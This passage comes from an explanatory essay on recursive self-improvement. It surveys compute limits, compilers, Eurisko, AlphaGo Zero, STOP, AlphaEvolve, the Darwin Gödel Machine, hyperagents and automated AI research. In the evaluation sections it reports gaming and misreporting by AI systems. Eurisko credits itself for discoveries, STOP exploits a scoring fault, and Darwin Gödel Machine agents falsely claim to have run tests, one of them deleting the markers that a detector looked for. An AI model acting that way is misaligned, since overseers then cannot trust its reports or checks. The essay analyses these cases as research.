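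A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold per year, but small models gained less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold per year. Much of what people call software progress therefore depended on hardware growing at the same time. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, but Gundlach's experiments suggest otherwise for the largest models.

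Fixed hardware can still be large. An AI confined to one of today's largest data centres could use every method that works well at that scale. But it would miss the further gains that come from moving to a larger scale, and it would have to find improvements that work at its existing scale, which have come more slowly.

It is also unclear how much each gain in efficiency increases ability. Genewein and colleagues consider that new capabilities may grow in proportion to effective compute (hardware gains multiplied by software gains), or that each further step may take a constant multiple of the effective compute needed for the last. If every step needs ten times as much, a 1,000-fold gain yields three steps.

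### Memory in current models

A language model's weights store what it learned during training. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than four B200 chips can hold. Better software can reduce this to about 200 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

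Facts are harder to compress than skills, because unrelated facts can't be compressed below their information content. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. By that estimate, Llama's weights could hold about 100 gigabytes of facts. A much smaller model might reason just as well, but it would have to look up more facts.

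The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything new has to go into its context, the text it can take into account at once. This takes a lot of memory. For each token, Llama stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 126 layers, which it uses when processing later tokens. At two bytes per number, this comes to about half a megabyte for a token that takes up about four bytes as plain text. A full context of 128,000 tokens needs about 66 gigabytes.

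Each new token must also be compared with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the context's length. If these comparisons took up most of the computing time, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would allow a context only about 32 times as long. Newer designs reduce both memory use and the number of comparisons by compressing old tokens or ignoring most of them, at the risk of discarding information the model needs later.

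External storage has no such limit. A system can write notes, programs and test results to disk, where a terabyte is cheap, which lets AI agents work on projects too long for their context. But the model can use a note only after finding it and reading it back into the context, and it probably won't look for an old result that it hasn't identified as relevant. Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilisation. The ant might succeed in some sense, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

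Unlike the ant, an AI can train on its own notes and so move their contents into its weights. Every copy of the model can then use that information without searching the notes. But the training takes compute and can damage skills the model already had, so the system still has to test the new version against the old one.

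## What have self-improving programs achieved in experiments?

Programs have improved themselves since the 1960s. The most common example is a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can translate its own source code. If it also rearranges programs to make them run faster, it can make itself faster.

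### The compiler that compiles itself

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a compiler can improve itself, but only up to a point. Olsen summarises the essay in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

It gets there almost immediately. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that makes programs run 20% faster. At first, they can translate its source code only with the old compiler.

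| Compiler | Translated by | Its own speed | Programs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First build | old compiler | normal | 20% faster |
| Second build | first build | 20% faster | 20% faster |
| Third build | second build | 20% faster | 20% faster |

The third build is identical to the second because the first and second builds translate the same source code in exactly the same way, though the second does so more quickly. Developers use this fact to look for bugs. The standard procedure for GCC, a widely used free compiler, is to build the compiler three times, and a further command checks that the last two builds match, according to the manual section *6.3.4 Makefile Targets*. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a compiler that speeds itself up once to an investor who buys a single bond.

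The obvious reply to Chiang is that a compiler never searches for new optimisations. It applies a list that people wrote, and it mustn't change what the program does. Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in *recursion magic*, then imagined a compiler that does search but runs out of time before it has tried every possible optimisation. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can try 20% more optimisations in the next pass. Assuming these are equally useful, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. Yudkowsky calls the assumption unrealistic, and it is probably too generous, since a sensible compiler would try the most useful optimisations first.

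So searching is not enough either if each gain leads to a gain only a fifth as large in the next round. A commenter on the essay adds that some compilers record how a program behaves in actual use and optimise it accordingly. GCC can build itself this way, with speed-ups the commenter calls worthwhile but modest.

Compilers have improved slowly even with people supplying the ideas. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs only once every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Chiang is right about compilers, but we can't infer much from his analogy about systems that can find changes nobody has listed for them.

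### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, built one of the first self-improving programs in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His program, Eurisko, used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics created or modified others, and could also modify themselves. For example, Eurisko changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Most random changes to a program break it, and by Lenat's account most of the conceptual work went into writing heuristics that would still work after being modified.

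Lenat applied Eurisko to chip design and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Eurisko tested its fleets in simulated battles. In 1981 it won a national tournament, having never played a human before, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had regularly reviewed its results and removed bad heuristics, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

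Eurisko eventually stopped finding useful improvements, and Lenat couldn't get it to make further progress. Yudkowsky thinks its changes were either blind or came from simple rules, and that it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most possibilities. Lenat thought it lacked common sense, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of everyday knowledge. On either explanation, Eurisko could change almost anything about its own methods but was bad at working out which changes to make.

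Eurisko also had trouble rating its heuristics, because the ratings depended partly on which discoveries it credited to them rather than on a clear result, such as who won a battle. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that after other heuristics made valuable discoveries, it added its name to the list of discoverers.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of Go and no human games, and learned entirely by playing against itself. The rules determine who has won, so every game gave it a clear result to learn from.

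AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations before each move. Because it looks ahead, the search usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. With the improved network, the search chooses still better moves, which become the next training data. DeepMind also made each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and adopted it only if it won more than 55%.

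After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

This is clear evidence that a self-improving system can become superhuman on finite hardware, at least in one domain. The improvement wasn't recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, because the program never got better at learning. People had designed the network, the search and the training procedure, and none of these changed. The program's progress also slowed as training continued, and it could only play Go.

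A program trained by self-play can have weaknesses that its own games rarely expose. In 2022, researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned from self-play. The new program won more than 97% of its games, mainly because KataGo misjudged stones arranged in a large loop. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. The rules had scored every training game correctly, but KataGo had rarely encountered such positions when playing itself.

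### Language models as a source of changes

Language models can suggest much better changes to a program than Eurisko's rules could, because they have learned from a great deal of human code. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used one in the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They began with a short program, the improver, which sends another program to a language model, asks for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well other programs performed after it had worked on them.

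With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds. The model suggested standard search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions, and the resulting improver also worked better on problems that the researchers hadn't used to develop it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse. Neither language model changed, so STOP could only find better ways of using them. One program exploited a fault in the scoring code to achieve an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

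AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, came closer to improving the model as well. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve tests each version, saves the promising ones in a database, and uses some of them as examples in later prompts. It found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969. Genewein and colleagues also mention its improvements to production chip circuits.

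DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the kernels involved in training Gemini. A kernel is a small piece of code that carries out a basic operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The new version ran 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini for its suggestions, it helped speed up the training of a later version of the model it runs on.

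The effect on training time was small because the kernel was a small part of the training run. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. Any gains beyond that have to come from other parts of the process, and a 1% saving is unlikely to make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding them. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that they would take months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve.

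Kernels suit this method because they are easy to evaluate. A computer can run a new kernel, check its output against the old one's, and time it, without human judgment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. Their system improves a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

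1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far. Every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

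After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves features such as better editing tools and ways to handle long contexts. The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive did not change. Zhang and colleagues say that such an agent could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out because it would take too much computation.

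They also tested two weaker versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, rather than the improved agents. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. The full system beat both. The first comparison is more important here because it suggests that the improved agents had also become better at making improvements. The second suggests that some agents with unimpressive scores were useful starting points for better ones.

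SWE-bench is a flawed benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults make the exact scores unreliable, but they probably don't explain the whole gain, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same kind of tests. The Polyglot result also supports a real improvement, because fewer models are likely to have trained on that benchmark.

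A bigger reason for caution is that the starting agent was deliberately simple. Anthropic had already reported a score of 49% in October 2024 for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a basic agent that its engineers had written. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents attempted only part of the benchmark. Still, the system seems to have roughly matched what competent human engineers had already achieved. Doing this automatically is impressive, but the experiment doesn't show that the system could go much further with the same model.

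### Improving the method of improvement

Several later systems try to choose or make changes more intelligently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants about 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants about 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A as a parent, but B is clearly the better choice for long-term improvement. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a problem, instead of waiting for the next round.

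The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed, hand-written procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. This works fairly well for programming, because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code. It would work much less well for an agent that writes poems, because getting better at poetry wouldn't help it edit its code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can rewrite both parts. It receives its own code, earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. The team tried it on programming, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robots, and grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

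On Polyglot it gained about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, so the ability to edit the improvement procedure brought no obvious advantage in coding. However, it did significantly better than the earlier system at reviewing papers and designing reward functions for robots, and these gains carried over to test problems not used during development.

The most interesting experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and used them to create agents for mathematics grading, which they still did effectively. When the researchers separated the hyperagents' two parts, the part that makes changes accounted for nearly all the benefit, and the part that had learned to review papers or design rewards contributed very little. Gains from one run also added to gains from later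 runs in a different setting.

This fits Yampolskiy's definition of recursive improvement better than any of the earlier systems, though on a small scale. The hyperagents had developed memory that lasted from one round to the next, and ways of tracking which changes had worked. A system can gain from starting to keep records only once, and later refinements will probably help less. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments used fixed tasks, evaluation and language models, and that the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They also kept the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments, though they report preliminary work on letting the system change it.

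Other researchers have started to let the evaluator change as well. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators develop together, and Escher-Loop, in which agents that improve other agents also improve themselves while the benchmark keeps changing. Changing the evaluator is worth trying because a fixed test stops being informative once the agents pass nearly all of it or adapt to its peculiarities. But it brings back the risk that the new evaluator is merely easier to satisfy.

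Most work still concerns programming, including the recent *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Chen and colleagues found that a self-modifying agent almost always changes only one carefully isolated component. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, is fairly optimistic about going further. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, as reported by Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in Der Spiegel. (Clune also co-founded a company that has raised over $650 million to build one.)

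### What the successful systems had in common

The best results came where a computer could test each change easily and reliably. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, each with a definite winner, and AlphaEvolve could time every kernel it produced. The coding agents had automated tests, which were less reliable but still caught many mistakes.

A system also needs a good source of possible changes. Eurisko could test its fleets in simulated battles, but it stopped producing useful ideas. STOP improved with GPT-4 and got worse with GPT-3.5, although the procedure and scoring were the same. A better evaluator would not have helped Eurisko or STOP with GPT-3.5, because it could only have rejected their bad suggestions.

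Improvement is recursive only if the gains also help with the next round. AlphaEvolve's kernel helped only slightly, because that kind of matrix multiplication was a small part of training. The coding agents' gains carried over more directly, since the agents used the same skill to solve the test problems and to edit themselves. Hyperagents had to learn to make improvements as a separate skill.

Keeping a variety of candidates also seems to help. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive of earlier agents, and hyperagents made little or no progress without theirs. Keeping this variety makes improvement more expensive, because the system has to build and test many agents that never lead to better ones. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, even though it didn't involve training a language model.

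People chose the goal for all these systems and wrote the test for most of them. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it limits what we can infer about a system that has to decide for itself what counts as a better AI.

### The evaluation problem

A self-improving system keeps the changes that its evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator makes mistakes, the system can raise its score by exploiting them, and a more capable search will find more of them to exploit. Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic and STOP's impossible accuracy are examples of this.

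More worryingly, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get the system to fix this, scoring agents with a detector that looked for special markers in their logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find. The researchers had explicitly told it not to do this. They noticed because they could inspect its changes, but an unattended system would have kept the agent as a success.

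Luck alone can also make an evaluator's scores misleading. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. The best score will probably be about 58% or 59%, even though the agents are equally good. This kind of luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, but it could easily produce a series of small improvements that aren't real. The usual remedy is to retest the winner on new tasks, which takes more computation and requires somebody to supply the tasks.

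Language models are particularly unreliable when they judge their own work. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make a correct answer worse. If a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests may share the program's mistakes. Consistency is also a poor guide to correctness, as in Lu's simulations. In one study, models answering questions about images learned to give consistent answers while making too little use of the images.

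Their survey also reports a comparison of "skills", written procedures that agents can load when needed. On one benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. This suggests that an agent can store its own advice without performing any better. Researchers are trying to close the gap between human-written and model-written skills, mostly by testing and revising the procedures.

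Even reliable tests don't guarantee steady progress. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write code, with rewards based on whether its programs passed or failed. Its success rate rose, then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was correct, so the training process was at fault. Two standard methods of keeping the model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. A system that checked its progress regularly could return to an earlier version, but this would only preserve existing gains.

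Making more attempts can also be a poor use of computation. In a comparison of 34 ways to get better answers from language models, including self-correction and debates between copies of a model, the largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times as much computation.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, considers verification the main obstacle. He told Schlak that a system may stop after its first round if it can't tell whether its new version is any good. He also points out that people still decide which part of the code the AI works on. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers check AI-written code line by line because, too often, part of it doesn't work.

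Human researchers also misjudge their results, so they repeat experiments, set some data aside for later tests, and try to prove each other wrong. An AI system could do the same, but some evaluations take far more time and computation than others. A computer can test a new kernel in seconds, whereas testing whether a new training method produces a better large model may require a months-long training run. Researchers can try the method on a small model first, but Gundlach's experiments suggest that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at large scale.

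## Does AI progress need many researchers and lucky discoveries?

People supplied the starting code, the language models and most of the tests for the self-improving programs built so far. Some sceptics doubt that a system could ever take over this work. They think AI advances because thousands of people try different things and a few get lucky, so a single system would be a poor substitute for the whole field, however intelligent it was.

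### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, defended this view in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A smart person who grew up in the jungle without them would achieve little. He writes that no individual can build a superhuman AI, though civilisation as a whole may eventually do so. That AI, like any one of us, could then help civilisation build better AI but couldn't build it alone.

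Yudkowsky replies that this follows only if no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, and he gives Go as a clear counterexample. In three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He adds that people combine their abilities inefficiently. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. An AI could also copy knowledge directly, whereas people have to teach it to each new generation from the beginning.

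He is right that civilisation's record is not an upper limit. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of quick games, whereas nobody can carry out millions of full-size training runs to find the best AI design. The Kasparov game is weak evidence too, since choosing one chess move at a time is very unlike research, where people can work on different problems.

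Chollet also thinks that outstanding intelligence brings little extra power, because the cleverest people don't solve problems that everyone else finds impossible. Aaronson named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky gave a better reply, which is that all human brains are very similar, so we can learn little about a mind with a quite different design by comparing average people with geniuses. For example, even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but nobody could have inferred from this that humans wouldn't.

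They disagree most sharply about what holds AI research back. Chollet claims that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck". Yudkowsky guesses that if researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, whereas computers 1,000 times faster would make it at most 5 times faster. His guess about computers now looks too low, since Gundlach's experiments suggest that many of the gains from better software appeared only because hardware was growing at the same time.

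### Ideas get harder to find

Chollet's best evidence comes from the history of science. He argues that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. His 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* had already described progress in his own field as roughly linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but he blames human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have the same problem.

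In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured how much more research it takes to sustain the same rate of progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but by the end keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers. The economists estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

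In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses findings like these to argue that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. The objection is serious because if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a system that gets a little better at research may still make slower progress.

However, the chip industry's output doubled twenty-one times, which is about a two-million-fold increase. Progress stayed rapid as research became harder because the industry could keep adding research effort, and an AI company can add automated researchers much faster than universities can train people. Whether improvements in AI would add enough research effort to offset the rising difficulty depends on how fast each grows. Bloom and his colleagues also calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by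 the wages of skilled workers, so their eighteen-fold increase includes spending on laboratories and equipment. Running eighteen times as many copies of an AI without adding computers for their experiments would not be an equivalent increase.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit research organisation, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that today's biggest innovations might come from only "double digits" of top researchers, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. But it is hard to tell whether those researchers were the best or the luckiest. If 5,000 researchers each have a 1% chance of making a major discovery, about 50 will make one, and they will look indispensable even though they were no more likely to succeed than the others.

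### Lucky discoveries in machine learning

AI's history includes plenty of luck. Nvidia designed its graphics cards for video games, and they happened to suit neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current boom, on two gaming cards. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware of the day, not because they are better than the alternatives.

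In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. To their surprise, one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not trained the network to do this. The next year, Radford was the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT, which also learned from raw text.

Two other OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, were training small networks to do arithmetic and accidentally left some of them running for days instead of hours. The networks memorised their examples early on but failed on new ones, then suddenly began to get the new ones right long after most people would have stopped the experiment. Researchers now call this "grokking" and study it to find out how networks learn.

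Researchers sometimes get lucky by trying several variants and finding one that works. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tried different versions of one layer in the transformer and found some that performed better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Meta later used one of them in its Llama models.

Chance also affects which results other researchers hear about. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

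These cases partly support the sceptics, because nobody could have planned the discoveries. But this kind of luck isn't limited to people, since an AI system that ran enough experiments would have accidents too. It would also have to notice which accidents were interesting. A system that kept only the changes that raised a fixed score would probably have stopped the arithmetic experiment on the first day.

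### Luck as search

Suppose one experiment in 10,000 leads to a breakthrough and nobody can tell in advance which one. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n experiments is then 1 − 0.9999^n. Suppose also that each experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one AI chip running for 1,000 hours.

| Experiments in a year | Chance of at least one breakthrough | GPUs in use all year |
|---|---|---|
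| 1,000 | about 10% | about 114 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | about 1,140 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 11,400 |

If one experiment in 10,000 produces a breakthrough, a group that runs 1,000 experiments a year will wait ten years for one on average, and people will call it luck if it comes in the first year. A group that runs 100,000 a year should expect about ten breakthroughs every year. Running that many would take a lot of computing power, but not an impossible amount, since xAI's Colossus data centre already had around 200,000 GPUs in 2025. So an AI company could in principle replace luck with enough experiments.

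The calculation assumes that every experiment tests a different idea, but copies of one model tend to propose the same ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Of the methods proposed for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), 98% relied on the same basic approach. For power-seeking, the figure was 95%. If 100,000 experiments contain only 1,000 distinct ideas, and the small differences between versions don't matter, the chance of a breakthrough falls back to about 10%.

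A shared blind spot is worse, because running more copies doesn't help at all. If there is a 50% chance that the breakthrough lies in a direction the model never considers, the chance of finding it can't rise above 50%. Human researchers follow fashions too, but they were educated differently and often disagree about which ideas are promising.

The copies can be made more varied. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if another language model rated it as sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. Human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

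Experiments that need a lot of compute are a bigger problem. A B200 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 1,000 hours, while training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Suppose researchers can tell that an idea works only from a run at least 1% as large as Grok 4's. Each experiment then takes about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and the 11,400 GPUs that could have run 100,000 small experiments in a year can run only about 65 of these. The chance of a breakthrough drops to 0.6%. *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the obstacles to an intelligence explosion, similarly argues that each new task costs more to solve as developers scale up.

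A small preliminary test can save most of this compute if it is reasonably accurate. If a 10-GPU-hour test can reject 99% of the bad ideas before the 1,000-GPU-hour experiments, testing 100,000 ideas takes a million GPU-hours and running full experiments on the survivors takes about another million, which together is a fiftieth of the original amount. Even if the test wrongly rejected half of the real breakthroughs, about five would be left. Good judgement about which ideas deserve a full experiment would have the same effect.

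Running experiments side by side also doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. An experiment that needs 1,000 GPU-hours takes six weeks on one GPU, so only eight or nine can run in succession in a year. Spreading each one over eight GPUs would allow about 70, if the work can be divided evenly among them.

### How many trials can intelligence save?

A computer simulation can help to explore the trade-off between choosing experiments well and running more of them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled agents that test hypotheses one at a time. Each successful test improves the agent's position and may open up further hypotheses. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of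 the hypotheses are useful, the chance that a given test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk gave his "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and his "superintelligent" agent a β of 0.9. The superintelligent agent's advantage under this formula depends on how rare useful hypotheses are.

| Useful share of hypotheses (r) | Regular agent's success rate | Superintelligent agent's success rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
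| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |

The speed-up can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9 times, and it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times in the full simulations. Every test also takes a fixed time that intelligence can't shorten. When tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when tests ran at computer speed.

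In the model, intelligence still matters because it reduces the number of trials needed. The limit of 9 comes from assuming that a regular agent already identifies the best option one time in ten. When Luuk used a nearly random agent instead, with a β of 0.0009, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times faster. In the example of breakthroughs that occur once in 10,000 experiments, a researcher who could raise the success rate to one in 100 would save 99% of the computing.

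The model leaves out other ways intelligence could help. Its agents can't invent a test that uses fewer resources, run several tests at once, or work out an answer by reasoning alone. Luuk acknowledges that the model is not an empirical one of real AI systems, and that the bottleneck he describes is weaker for purely digital work.

His point about the time each test takes is more convincing. AI research is digital, but a training run that lasts three months delays a superhuman researcher as much as an ordinary one. He also argues that no amount of intelligence makes up for missing knowledge. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments on the speed of light that prompted Einstein's theory. This is true, but an AI that has read the scientific literature starts with all of these and can build on them.

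### Open-ended research by AI agents

How much computing a self-improving system would need therefore depends heavily on its judgement. Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent's judgement with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's result as if it were a conference submission.

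They did this with two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ too much from the existing data of a model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional GPU credits.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on an error. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

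Even so, they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. They repeated this with their next ideas and ended up with the least interesting ones. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent changed direction significantly after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

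The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with, because other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but instead they added qualifications and narrowed their claims. The AI reviews mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Software faults reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset erased some of what the agent had learned. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model spent its credits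 in just over two days and produced another weak paper with a negative result, though it found a realistic dataset.

The results don't suggest that many more of these agents would have done better, because the agents weren't short of time or computing. More agents might help if there were a reliable way to choose among their papers. The AI reviewers could perhaps do this, since the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft in the main experiments. But both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

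### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got much better results. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score.

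The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method closed. If a model was honest in 60% of cases and training raised this to 80%, the method closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved the results on all of them. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

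The agents found working methods for all ten problems. The best method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models.

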